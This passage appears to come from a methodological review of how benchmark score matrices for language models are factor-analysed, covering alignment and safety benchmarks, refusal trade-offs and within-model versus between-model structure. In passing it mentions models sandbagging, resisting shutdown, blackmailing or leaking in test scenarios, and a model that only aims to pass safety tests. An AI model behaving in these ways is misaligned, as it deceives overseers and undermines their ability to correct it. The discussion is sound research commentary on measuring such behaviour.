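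Parallel analysis supported one component, but it was unlikely to detect a modest second one. Random tables with only 24 rows and 37 columns also produce large eigenvalues, so the threshold for the first component was 5.34, or 14% of the total variance. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their sample is small and that the structure may not be stable.

Self-preservation has the only negative loading, −0.113. Under Petrova and Burden's scoring guide, a model that supports keeping its own kill switch scores 5, so a negative loading would mean that models with better general scores support the switch slightly less. Petrova and Burden conclude the opposite, that models with better general alignment show less self-preserving behaviour, and suggest a possible tension between pursuing goals and accepting shutdown. The loading is too small to interpret, because with 24 models a correlation of −0.113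 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.49 to 0.30.

Some other low loadings probably reflect easy tests. Sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability) loads at 0.23 and evaluation awareness at 0.37, and models average 4.83 out of 5 on both. When nearly every model gets close to full marks, much of the remaining variation may be noise, which does not correlate with other scores.

### Transfer, or similar training for every behaviour

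Petrova and Burden infer that "training on one property may transfer to others", so developers may not need to work on each property separately. This is the change reading. They also suggest the predictor reading, a weaker claim that a model's general score might predict its behaviour on new tests.

Their list of limitations includes the alternative explanation that developers may apply similar training to all the behaviours. Suppose one company trains its models separately against deception, manipulation and privacy leaks, while another does little such training. The first company's models will score higher on all three, so the scores will correlate across the two companies' models. But training against deception alone might leave the other two unchanged.

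Models from the same provider tend to have similar published overall scores. The three Claude models rank first, second and fourth, and the three Mistral models take the last three places. Differences between providers account for about 85% of the variance in these scores, compared with an average of about 35% if the provider labels were assigned at random. This fits the explanation based on similar training, but it doesn't rule out transfer, because one provider's models also share data, architecture and methods. Deciding between the two explanations requires training one model on a single behaviour and retesting it on the other 36. Experiments on spillover between propensities do this on a smaller scale.

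### How far safety scores overlap with capability

The alignment component might also reflect capability. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between it and the Epoch Capabilities Index across the 19 models that had both scores. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment. With 19 models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.88, so the shared variance could be from 16% to 78%.

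*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. Developers can therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical conduct in text-based games, instead correlated negatively with capability.

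Newer work finds the same overlap for some tests and the reverse for others. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. BBQ questions describe ambiguous situations where the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model may fail because of prejudice or poor reasoning. But benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated strongly and negatively with capability.

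In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined models that act as agents and measured capability with two knowledge tests. Across 21 models, more capable ones were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios (rank correlation −0.44). When the panel grew to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was large enough that it may not have changed. Among models from the same developer, it averaged −0.14. The same-developer average was 0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

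*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, gives a similar result for one pair of models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks whose creators report that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own, but it did not verify those reports.

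The correlation of 0.72 therefore applies to Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours and 19 models. A different set of safety tests could give a correlation that is near zero or negative.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found no single safety dimension. They ran eight benchmarks on up to 192 models. They used the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but applied it to individual questions, or items, instead of whole benchmarks. They fitted the curve separately to each benchmark, which gave each model one ability score per benchmark, and then ran a factor analysis on the scores of the 134 models with complete results.

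Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor solution fitted badly, and only the three-factor solution passed the usual threshold on the comparative fit index. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was nearly uncorrelated with truthfulness (r = 0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (r = 0.65). Because the criteria for choosing the number of factors did not fully agree, they treat only the presence of at least two factors as robust.

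The refusal factor shows why a single safety score can mislead. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, load at the opposite end from OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. OR-Bench-Hard's correlations with the other two lie between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore gain on HarmBench and lose on OR-Bench-Hard by refusing more of everything.

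The direction of scoring also affects the correlations. The mean correlation among these three benchmarks is −0.18 when each is scored as its makers intended. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means more refusal, raises the mean to 0.78. The first component's share of the variance is the same either way, because a component can give a test a negative weight. A large share can therefore reflect a trade-off, and readers need the signs of the loadings to tell a trade-off from a positive manifold.

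### Several dimensions inside HarmBench

Even one safety benchmark may contain several dimensions. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using the published results of 81 models on 398 items. About half the items are direct harmful requests. The rest either place such a request in a longer context or ask for copyrighted text.

Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them with models that had different numbers of dimensions. They measured error with log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The best one-dimensional model had a log-loss of 0.322. A model with separate dimensions for direct, contextual and copyright items reduced it to 0.258, which means the typical probability assigned to the actual response rose from about 72% to 77%.

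Copyright items account for much of the difference, plausibly because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. Without these items, using two dimensions instead of one reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The dimensions for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785. The results are good evidence that HarmBench mixes different behaviours, but weaker evidence that refusing a direct request and refusing one in context are separate traits.

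The audit also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated refusal ability. They differed on 13 items when the audit used a single overall score, but on only one when it gave each type of item its own score. Part of the apparent difference between developers may therefore come from combining unlike items into one score. Stewart and colleagues caution that separate scores could also absorb real differences between the companies.

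### Why the answer depends on the analysis

| Study | Table analysed | What each cell holds | Dimensions supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 models, 37 behaviours | Average judge score | One |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 models, 8 benchmarks | Estimated ability | At least two, reported as three |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 models, 398 items | Pass or fail | More than one |
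| Wang and colleagues | 18 models, 5 variables | Rank | None passed parallel analysis |

None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours is over-refusal, so no column in their table directly opposed refusing harmful requests. Their judge also gave the top score to responses that were both appropriate and helpful, which combines two qualities that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found to conflict. Desai and colleagues found that refusal and over-refusal were strongly inversely related, and that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly.

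The scoring method can also create similarity. In Desai and colleagues' data, the use of a language model as judge in both benchmarks predicted their correlation better than a shared concept did. Petrova and Burden used one judge for every behaviour, so any general bias it had towards certain kinds of answers could raise all the correlations. In their checks, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of 50 conversations, and it showed almost no bias towards Claude models. But the judge and the human raters rarely agreed on which specific faults a response had, so their agreement on overall quality doesn't show that the judge can separate 37 behaviours.

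The correlation between two tests can depend heavily on which models are included. Wang and colleagues first found a trade-off between recognising harmless agent behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. The choice of models also determines which tests can contribute to a component. Stewart and colleagues had to leave out three other refusal datasets because nearly every model passed nearly every item, although those datasets might still separate weaker models.

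*Items or totals.* Averaging many items strengthens whatever they share. Imagine 37 tests with 24 items each, about the number of scenarios per behaviour in Petrova and Burden's study. Suppose that items correlate at 0.12 within a test and at 0.10 across tests. The first component of the full table of items then explains only about 10% of the variance. The averages of any two tests, however, correlate at

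24 × 0.10 / (1 + 23 × 0.12) = 0.64

and the first component of the table of averages explains about 65%. The models and their answers are the same in both tables, but averaging has removed most of the variation specific to single items.

Item-level analysis can instead find too many dimensions, because small groups of similarly worded questions can look like dimensions. One check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues on their individual items allowed up to 22 components, which they considered an overcount because the table had far more items than models.

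### A questionnaire that models answer about themselves

Personality research on language models often uses questionnaires written for people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items about behaviours typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 items that asked for agreement with a statement produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

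Unlike most score matrices, this one included repeated answers from each model. Contreras used the first 15 runs to find the factors and the other 15 to check them. Averaging each model's first 15 runs into a single row, which removes all variation within models, left the factors almost unchanged. Their congruence with the original factors was at least 0.990, where 1 means identical loadings. The five factors therefore describe differences between models. This check can't show whether a model that answers more boldly than usual on one run also answers less deferentially on that run.

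The factors were less stable when Contreras left out one developer at a time, though usually at most one factor weakened noticeably. The congruence of verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models, and that of guardedness fell to 0.806 without Anthropic's three. GPT-5.4 Nano probably explains much of the drop in verbosity's congruence. Its self-reported verbosity was 3.72 standard deviations below the mean, and it accounts for about 58% of the variance in that measure.

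To compare these self-descriptions with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. Across the five factors, the correlation between self-report and human ratings averaged 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness it was −0.14, even though the human ratings were most reliable on that factor. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but its interval included zero, and much of the correlation depends on one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which the human raters also put lowest. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = 0.12).

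The human ratings covered answers to 20 prompts and were only moderately reliable, which limits how high the correlations could have been. But ratings by language models agreed with the human ratings at 0.51 on average, so the behavioural measure picked up real differences. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to the original one.

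This is direct evidence against the disposition reading of these factors, at least for tendencies that are supposed to carry over from questionnaires to conversation. The factors are reliable and replicate across runs, but they describe how models differ in answering a questionnaire, which predicts little about how the same models differ elsewhere.

### Why a general factor does not imply a single goal

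A general alignment factor describes how models differ from one another. It can't show that each model has one underlying aim, good or bad, that shapes everything it does, because behaviours within a single model may vary together in a different pattern.

Suppose that every model had 37 unconnected habits, each learned from its own training examples. If some developers supplied more and better examples for all 37, the scores would correlate across models, and the table would have a general factor even though no model had an overall aim. Developer effort that accounted for 54% of the variance in each score would produce Petrova and Burden's mean correlation of 0.54.

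Models with different aims could also have the same component score. A model that aims to be honest and a model that aims only to pass safety tests would both behave well when tested. A model that flatters users, reveals private data and gives in to jailbreaks would score badly on many behaviours, but it might have no aim of its own and simply comply with the latest message.

Evidence that a model has a goal would have to come from how that model's behaviour changes with its circumstances. A model that pursues an outcome should switch methods when its usual one stops working, and stop once it has reached the outcome. A researcher could test this by blocking one method at a time and recording what the model does next. A score matrix does not record these changes, because it averages over the situations in which they would appear.

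## Why structure across models need not hold within one model

Each score in the matrix is an average of many separate results. In the unaveraged results, two tests could correlate because some models do better than others on both, or because a single model's scores on both shift together from one occasion to the next. One correlation can be positive while the other is negative, and averaging removes nearly all of the within-model variation.

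### Splitting the covariance

Covariance measures how far two tests depart from their means together. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. When the data include several results per model, a standard identity called the law of total covariance splits the covariance into two parts:

T = B + W

T is the covariance matrix of all the results pooled, and B is the covariance matrix of the models' averages. W is the mean of the covariance matrices computed separately from each model's own results. The identity holds because a result's difference from the overall mean equals its difference from its model's average plus that average's difference from the overall mean. The products of these last two differences sum to zero because each model's differences from its own average sum to zero.

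Now suppose that each cell of a score matrix averages n independent results. The covariance matrix of the table then estimates

B + W/n

When each cell averages 100 results, only 1% of W remains, and it acts as sampling noise. The score matrix therefore estimates B. Adding more models makes that estimate more precise but provides no information about W, because each new row also contains only averages.

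Averaging removes only the effects of conditions that vary across the results. If a leaderboard runs every test with the same prompt, averaging a thousand runs will not remove the effect of that prompt, and the score in the cell describes the model only under that prompt.

### Three models and two tests

Suppose three models take two tests under two settings, and each model is tested half the time in each setting. Switching settings changes the two scores by the same amounts for every model.

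| Model | Average on tests 1 and 2 | First setting (+5, −5) | Second setting (−5, +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | (40, 45) | (45, 40) | (35, 50) |
| Middle | (60, 65) | (65, 60) | (55, 70) |
| Strongest | (80, 85) | (85, 80) | (75, 90) |

The two average scores rise together across models, so the correlation between models is +1. Within each model, one score rises exactly when the other falls, so the correlation is −1.

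The three models' averages lie 20 points below, at, and 20 points above the overall mean on both tests, so every entry of B is (400 + 0 + 400)/3 = 266.7. Within each model, both variances are 25 and the covariance is −25. Adding these to B gives variances of 291.7 and a covariance of 241.7 for the pooled data, so the pooled correlation is 0.83.

The first component of the pooled data weights the two tests equally and accounts for 91.4% of the total variance (533.3 of 583.3). Both scores rise together along this component. Within any single model, however, the scores vary only along the second component, which accounts for the remaining 8.6%.

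Switching from the second setting to the first raises the test 1 score by 10 points and lowers the test 2 score by 10, whereas a regression line fitted to the pooled data would predict a gain of about 8 points on test 2.

The 91.4% figure also depends on how much the three models differ. If their averages were only 5 points apart, at (55, 60), (60, 65) and (65, 70), the trade-off would become the first component and explain 60% of the variance, even though each model would respond to the settings exactly as before.

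This example is deliberately extreme. A setting could just as well raise both scores in every model, and the table of averages would be the same. But such reversals, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, do occur in practice. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives typing as an example. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they are more experienced, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster.

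### What counts as an occasion for a frozen model

A model with fixed weights contributes one row to a score matrix. With only one row, no benchmark's score varies, so there are no correlations between benchmarks. To ask whether algebra and translation performance are correlated within this model, a researcher must first specify the occasions over which its performance varies.

Days are a natural way to pair one person's test scores, because a bad night's sleep can affect every test taken the next day. A frozen model has no equivalent of a day. A researcher could run an algebra test and a translation test 100 times each, but the seventh algebra run is no more related to the seventh translation run than to any other translation run. Pairing the runs by number would give a correlation near zero however the model works.

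An informative occasion needs a feature that applies to both tests, such as a system prompt, a level of reasoning effort, an assigned persona or a long preceding conversation. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* draws a related distinction between random and structured variability in people, and argues for studying the structured kind. In personality research, structured variability often takes the form of if-then patterns. For example, a person might act more extraverted in familiar company than among strangers.

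Within one model, two tests can be positively correlated over one set of occasions and negatively correlated over another. Giving the model more time to reason may raise its scores in mathematics and programming together, while a strict limit on answer length may lower its scores on proofs but raise them on short factual questions.

### Ergodicity and its two conditions

The psychologist Peter Molenaar used a concept from statistical mechanics, ergodicity, to state when results for a population also describe its members. In an ergodic process, following one unit for a long time gives the same statistics as observing many units at a few moments. This requires two conditions:

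- *Homogeneity.* The same statistical process governs every unit.
- *Stationarity.* The means, variances and covariances of that process stay constant over time.

Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, write these conditions as constraints on a model of many people measured on many occasions. Every parameter, including those that set each person's average, must have the same value for all people at all times.

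If every language model followed the same stable process, all would have the same long-run averages, so B would be zero and T would equal W. A single result from each of many models would then have the same covariance as many results from one model. But the models' scores in a matrix of long-run averages would differ only by sampling noise, so ranking the models would be pointless.

Language models therefore do not meet the homogeneity condition. Their average scores differ, as leaderboards show, and they may also respond differently to the same change. A prompt that raises one model's scores may lower another's, and only some models have adjustable reasoning effort.

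Language models can come closer to stationarity than any person does. A model with fixed weights that starts each conversation afresh doesn't get tired and can't learn from earlier test questions. Stationarity fails if the developer changes the weights without changing the product name, if the system carries memories from one conversation to the next, or if the measurements span several checkpoints of a training run.

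Any models worth comparing differ in their average scores, so strict ergodicity cannot hold for them. The correlations within models could still resemble those between models, but this would be an empirical finding about particular models, tests and occasions.

### A factor between people as a cause within a person

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) accept that the factor in a standard factor model is real and that differences in it can cause differences in scores between people. But they argue that the model does not support the further claim that the factor produces each person's scores.

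A cause has to vary along with its effect. In a standard factor model, each person has a fixed position on the factor, and a constant cannot account for variation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that even the sentence "if Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" gets its content from comparing Einstein with someone else, just as "if Einstein had had the intelligence of a fruit fly" draws on what we know about fruit flies. Treating a difference between people as a force within one person is the fallacy of division, the mistake of attributing to a part what is true of the whole.

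Height is an exception, because differences in height mean the same thing within a person as between people, and we know how to produce them. If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached a higher shelf, and platform shoes would have had the same effect as replacing him with a taller man. Borsboom and colleagues accept that intelligence may be like height in this way, but they claim that someone has to show it, and that even a thousand successful replications of a factor model on comparisons between people would not do so.

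A probability in a test model can also mean two things. Suppose that people two standard deviations below the mean in intelligence have a 0.70 probability of answering an item correctly, and that John is one of them. This could mean that John would answer correctly on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of people at his level would always get the item right and the other 30% would always get it wrong. Testing each person once produces the same data either way. Local homogeneity is the assumption that the model holds for each individual as well as for the population. It does not follow from the model's other assumptions.

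Borsboom and colleagues regard this assumption as untestable in people, because testing it would require erasing John's memory between attempts. A researcher can easily test it in a language model by asking the same question in many new conversations. Repetition would distinguish a model that solves the same 70% of a benchmark's questions every time from one that solves each question on 70% of attempts.

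The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some of its members. He argued that this follows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which intervening on a cause changes its effect. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a position on a factor is relative. If John scores 1 on the general factor, that means only that about 84% of people score below him. An intervention could lower his score to 0 either by changing John or by raising everyone else and leaving John as he was.

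Component scores of language models are relative in the same way. In the invented example, the strongest model's average on test 1 is 1.22 standard deviations above the mean. Adding a fourth model with averages of (90, 95) to the table lowers that figure to 0.65, even though the original model still scores 80 and its weights have not changed.

However, Borsboom does not recommend interpreting the factor as only a description of where people stand relative to one another, because research on the genes for intelligence or the effect of antidepressants on depression would then make little sense. Under that interpretation, it would make equally little sense to search for a general ability inside a language model. Weinberger's objection does not rule out a claim about relative position, but that claim is much weaker than one about a mechanism.

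### Daily cognitive performance in 101 adults

Psychologists had a century of evidence for a general factor between people before anyone thoroughly compared that structure with the structure within individuals. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) did so in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. Over roughly six months, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 took nine tasks on about 100 days each. Three tasks measured perceptual speed, three measured episodic memory (recalling word lists, for example) and three measured working memory. Longer test sessions before and after the daily phase provided the correlations between people.

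For each participant, the researchers computed the correlations among the nine tasks across days and compared them with the correlations among the same tasks across people. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two correlation matrices are identical and grows as one approximates the other less well. The average divergence was 5.90. If each person's daily results had followed the between-person correlations, sampling error alone would have produced a divergence of about 0.85. No participant's 95% confidence interval included that value.

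The general factor was also much weaker within people. The nine weights of the first component add up to at most 3, when all of them are equal. Their sum was 2.93 between people, so the component was almost a plain average of the tasks. Within people the sum averaged 2.08, and it fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends from each person's results. So much of the apparent general factor in the daily data came from gradual changes such as improvement with practice.

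Removing the trends from the daily data lowered perceptual speed's loading on the general factor from 0.55 to −0.06. Trends across a language model's checkpoints could inflate loadings in the same way.

Schmiedek and colleagues then tried to predict each participant's result on one task from that day's results on the other eight. Predictions based on the person's own daily correlations worked best. With trends removed, predictions based on correlations between people were, for almost all tasks, no better than guessing the person's usual score. Correlations within people likewise predicted differences between people poorly.

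Participants also differed from one another, so homogeneity failed. The average divergence between pairs of participants was 6.84 in the raw data and 3.01 after trends were removed. Stationarity failed too, because the correlations across people changed from the first test sessions to the last.

Measurement error probably explains part of why the general factor is weaker within a person, because the same amount of error matters more if scores vary less from day to day than they do between people. But an earlier analysis of the study found reliable differences between days on all nine tasks. Error also can't explain correlations that are higher within a person than between people, a pattern that one participant with a typical divergence showed for perceptual speed and working memory.

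Practice is a more serious complication because it changed what some of the tasks measured. The correlation between the speed tasks and an established test of perceptual speed dropped from 0.58 to 0.28 over the study. The results also cover only young adults and three kinds of ability. The general factor did coincide with working memory both between and within people, so the two levels agreed in that respect.

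Schmiedek and colleagues suggest how the structure across people could differ from the structure within one person. On a given day, a person may put effort into one task at the expense of another, which makes their scores on the two tasks correlate negatively. Over years, the same person may learn both skills in a good school, so people with better schooling will do better on both tasks. Other accounts also explain the general factor without a single cause. For example, Godfrey Thomson's theory holds that tests draw on overlapping samples of many small processes.

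### Six studies of mood, anxiety and heart rate

Fisher and colleagues made a similar comparison with six existing datasets. Each dataset measured the same people many times, so the researchers could compute a correlation across one person's measurements or across many people's measurements on a single occasion. They compared nine correlations, and the within-person and between-person averages agreed in four cases and disagreed in five.

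The first dataset included 43 people with generalised anxiety or major depression and 35 healthy volunteers, who answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. Depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 between people but only 0.40 within the average person, with individual correlations ranging from −0.11 to 0.89. Fear and avoidance correlated at 0.46 between people and 0.23 within them.

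Positive and negative feelings gave more consistent results. In a sample of people waiting to start a mindfulness course, they correlated at −0.50 between people and −0.58 within the average person. Researchers therefore have to check each pair of measures to see whether a group result carries over, even on average.

Fisher and colleagues stress that the correlations varied two to four times as much across individuals as across groups. Every "group" in a dataset consisted largely of the same people at different moments, so the group correlations were likely to be similar, which makes that ratio less informative. The spread across individuals still matters. With about 130 reports per person, sampling error in a correlation of 0.40 should be roughly 0.07. The standard deviation across individuals was 0.22 for mood and worry, so most of the spread probably reflects real differences between people.

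Complete reversals also occur in human data. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* analysed brain scans and behavioural data from more than 4,000 people and found that associations between brain activity and behaviour often had one sign across people and the opposite sign within individuals.

This evidence weakens the argument by analogy that a general factor across models suggests a general ability in each model because the same inference works for people. The inference did poorly in the most direct test on people, though none of this shows how language models vary.

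### When a group result does carry over

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019) replied in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that this condition is too strong. A group result can still apply to individuals once the analyst accounts for how they differ or change over time. Adolf and Fried call this conditional equivalence and see ergodicity as one end of a continuum.

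The invented example illustrates their point. The three models differ in their averages, so the data are not ergodic. But if the analyst subtracts each model's own average from its results, all three rows become (+5, −5) and (−5, +5). The correlation is then −1, which is correct for every model. Someone who knew that the models responded alike could test one of them under both settings and generalise to the other two. The subtraction works only with separate results for each setting, because subtracting each model's average from a table of averages leaves only zeros.

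Adolf and Fried also point out that random assignment lets researchers estimate an average effect within a person by comparing different people. In a clinical trial, each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, yet doctors use the result to decide what to prescribe to individuals. Because chance determined who received the drug, the difference between the groups estimates the average effect within a person, provided that the effect is stable over time. Researchers could likewise assign one of two settings at random to each of many language models and test each model once. In the example, models given the first setting would score, on average, 10 points higher on test 1 and 10 points lower on test 2, even though no model had been tested under both settings.

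Even if training recipes were assigned to models at random, the measured effect would still be an average across models. An effect of 10 points could mean 10 points for every model, or 20 for half of them and none for the rest. Developers do not assign recipes at random, so an ordinary leaderboard lacks the advantage of such an experiment.

### Measurement invariance

Another route from groups to individuals depends on whether the tests measure the same thing at both levels. This property, measurement invariance, means that a person's expected score depends only on the factor, and not on who the person is or when the test takes place. Adolf and colleagues express it with the equation

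y = τ + Λη + ε

Here y is the list of scores and η is the list of factor values, which may differ between people and change over time. The baseline scores τ, the loadings Λ and the variance of the errors ε must be the same for every person and occasion. If they are, a difference in η means the same thing whether it is between two people or between two days for one person. This requirement is weaker than ergodicity because people can still differ in their averages and in how their factors change.

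Invariance would make the height analogy more plausible, but it would not show that the factor varies within anyone. The invented example satisfies the equation perfectly with two factors, g and s:

test 1 = g + s

test 2 = 5 + g − s

g is 40, 60 or 80, depending on the model, and s is +5 or −5, depending on the setting. The equations hold for every model and setting, but g never changes within a model, and the average of s never differs between models. A researcher could establish complete invariance here and still be wrong to expect any available setting to change a model's g.

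Adolf and colleagues tried the method on three students from a group of 22 who had rated themselves on 30 adjectives for 90 days. They used six adjectives for extraversion and six for agreeableness. The best-fitting models had the same loadings for all three students, which suggests that their moods varied along the same dimensions. But the baselines differed, so two students with the same level of agreeableness might still give themselves different ratings for "helpful". The study illustrates the method but can't show how common invariance is, because the researchers picked students with well-behaved data and assumed the same two factors for each.

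A language model could show the same mixture. If one benchmark's scoring program often rejects the format of the model's answers, the model's baseline on that benchmark will be too low, but its scores might still respond to extra reasoning time in the pattern that the loadings predict.

### A test of the causal interpretation

A one-factor model can fit well under many causal arrangements. For example, every influence on the scores may act through the factor, or influences may act on the tests individually. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, found a way to check the first arrangement without observing the factor.

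Suppose that each standardised score follows a one-factor model, X_i = λ_i η + ε_i, with loading λ_i. Let Z be any other variable, such as whether a person received a treatment. If Z is related to the scores only through η, then a change in Z that shifts the average of η by some amount d must shift the average of each score by λ_i d. The shifts must therefore be proportional to the loadings:

shift in X_i / λ_i = shift in X_j / λ_j

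For example, if two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 on the same factor, a treatment that acts only through that factor and raises the first score by 0.45 standard deviations should raise the second by 0.30. If the second score does not change, the treatment did not act through the factor alone.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied this to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire that had long seemed to measure a single factor. They used data from 12,135 people and took Z to be whether a person died within four years. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, greater agreement with any of four items was associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. The fifth item, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", was almost unrelated to mortality. The test rejected the interpretation in which one factor accounts for every association (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). A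 second version of the test, which does not rely on estimated loadings, also rejected it.

A scale can still be useful after such a rejection, but the rejection does not show which causal structure is correct. Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the scale might fail with another treatment or outcome. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would want the proportions to hold across many treatments and outcomes before treating the factor as a cause.

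Training that improves a language model through a general ability should raise its score on every benchmark in proportion to that benchmark's loading on the ability. The extra training on code that turned Llama 2 into CodeLlama raised the programming score but lowered six others. At least some of its effects therefore cannot have come through a single factor on which all seven benchmarks load positively.

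A formal version would be difficult to run on a score matrix because the method relies on large samples of independent cases, and most tables in this field have fewer than 200 rows, many from the same model families. If Z is the developer or the year of release, proportional shifts would support a common factor in the differences between models, but to support a claim about change within a model, Z has to be something a researcher does to that model.

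## Different causes that produce the same dominant component

The correlations in a score matrix could come from one ability inside each model, from elements that different tests share, from skills that strengthen one another, or from developers who work on every skill at once. Any of these can make a single component dominate the matrix, but they imply different things about the inside of a model, and so about the effects of training or altering it.

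### A single shared ability

Spearman's explanation is the simplest. Each model has some amount g of one ability, and if every test depends on it equally, the standardised score on test i is

zᵢ = √r · g + √(1 − r) · sᵢ

where sᵢ is a skill specific to that test. Any two tests then correlate at r. With eight tests and r = 0.5, the first component accounts for about 56% of the variance. If the tests have different loadings, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings, so the columns of the correlation matrix are multiples of one another (apart from the diagonal). Spearman took this pattern as evidence of a general factor.

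If the explanation is right, each model contains a quantity that a researcher could in principle find and raise. Raising it would lift each score in proportion to that test's loading. Psychologists have long looked for such a quantity in people. The candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size, but van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues report in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that none has been generally accepted as the single cause.

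For language models, Krakauer suggests that the shared mechanism might be the transformer network design that most of them use or the training objective of predicting text. But a component reflects only differences between models, so the single ability would have to be one that varies among them, such as how well each has learned to reason from information in its prompt.

### Thomson's overlapping elements

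Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, reproduced Spearman's pattern with dice. Ten imaginary tests shared a set of 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards several, though no more than five. Thomson and his students threw all the dice once for each imaginary boy and added up the dice belonging to each test. Two tests correlate because they have dice in common. For example, one test had 20 dice and another had 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24.

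Thomson compared these expected correlations with those from a second design, in which 19 dice counted towards all ten tests and so formed a true general factor. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson calculated that telling them apart would require a sample of more than 1,000 people. The dice scores of 36 imaginary boys also passed Spearman's test for a general factor. Thomson concluded only that the correlations leave open whether general ability exists.

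In this experiment Thomson arranged the overlaps by hand. In later versions of the theory, which Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, reviews critically, chance determines which elements a test requires. Suppose that each model has N elements, such as facts or small procedures, whose strengths vary independently from model to model. A test score is the sum of the elements that the test requires. If one test requires a random fraction p₁ of them and another requires p₂, they share about p₁p₂N elements, and their correlation is

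p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

When both fractions equal p, the correlation is p. Eight tests that each require half of the elements therefore correlate at about 0.5, and the first component takes about 56% of the variance, the same share as in the example with a single ability. But only about one element in 256 contributes to all eight tests, and each element has a negligible effect on any score.

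A one-factor model would give each of these tests a loading of √p. A high loading would therefore mean that a test requires many elements, not that it measures some ability especially purely. Training a model on algebra would improve its translation only to the extent that translation requires the same elements. *Measuring mental capacity* describes the two theories as statistically indistinguishable, though they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

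Purely random overlap is less plausible when the correlations are very high. To produce the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data, each benchmark would have to require nearly four-fifths of everything that varies between models, which is hard to believe of both a science test and a programming test. If the overlap is less random, benchmarks could require fewer elements and still have the same correlations, because most of them require a model to read a question closely and keep track of intermediate results. Similar tests should also share more elements than dissimilar ones. Ilić and Gignac think it plausible that the similarity of their tests inflated their general factor.

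Tredoux objects that Thomson's elements are just general ability cut into pieces, since the theory assumes that each piece can contribute to any test. This is a fair criticism of Thomson's claim that chance alone explains the pattern. Still, whether the pieces are independent matters in practice, because a developer could strengthen independent pieces a few at a time, whereas a single ability would rise or fall as a whole.

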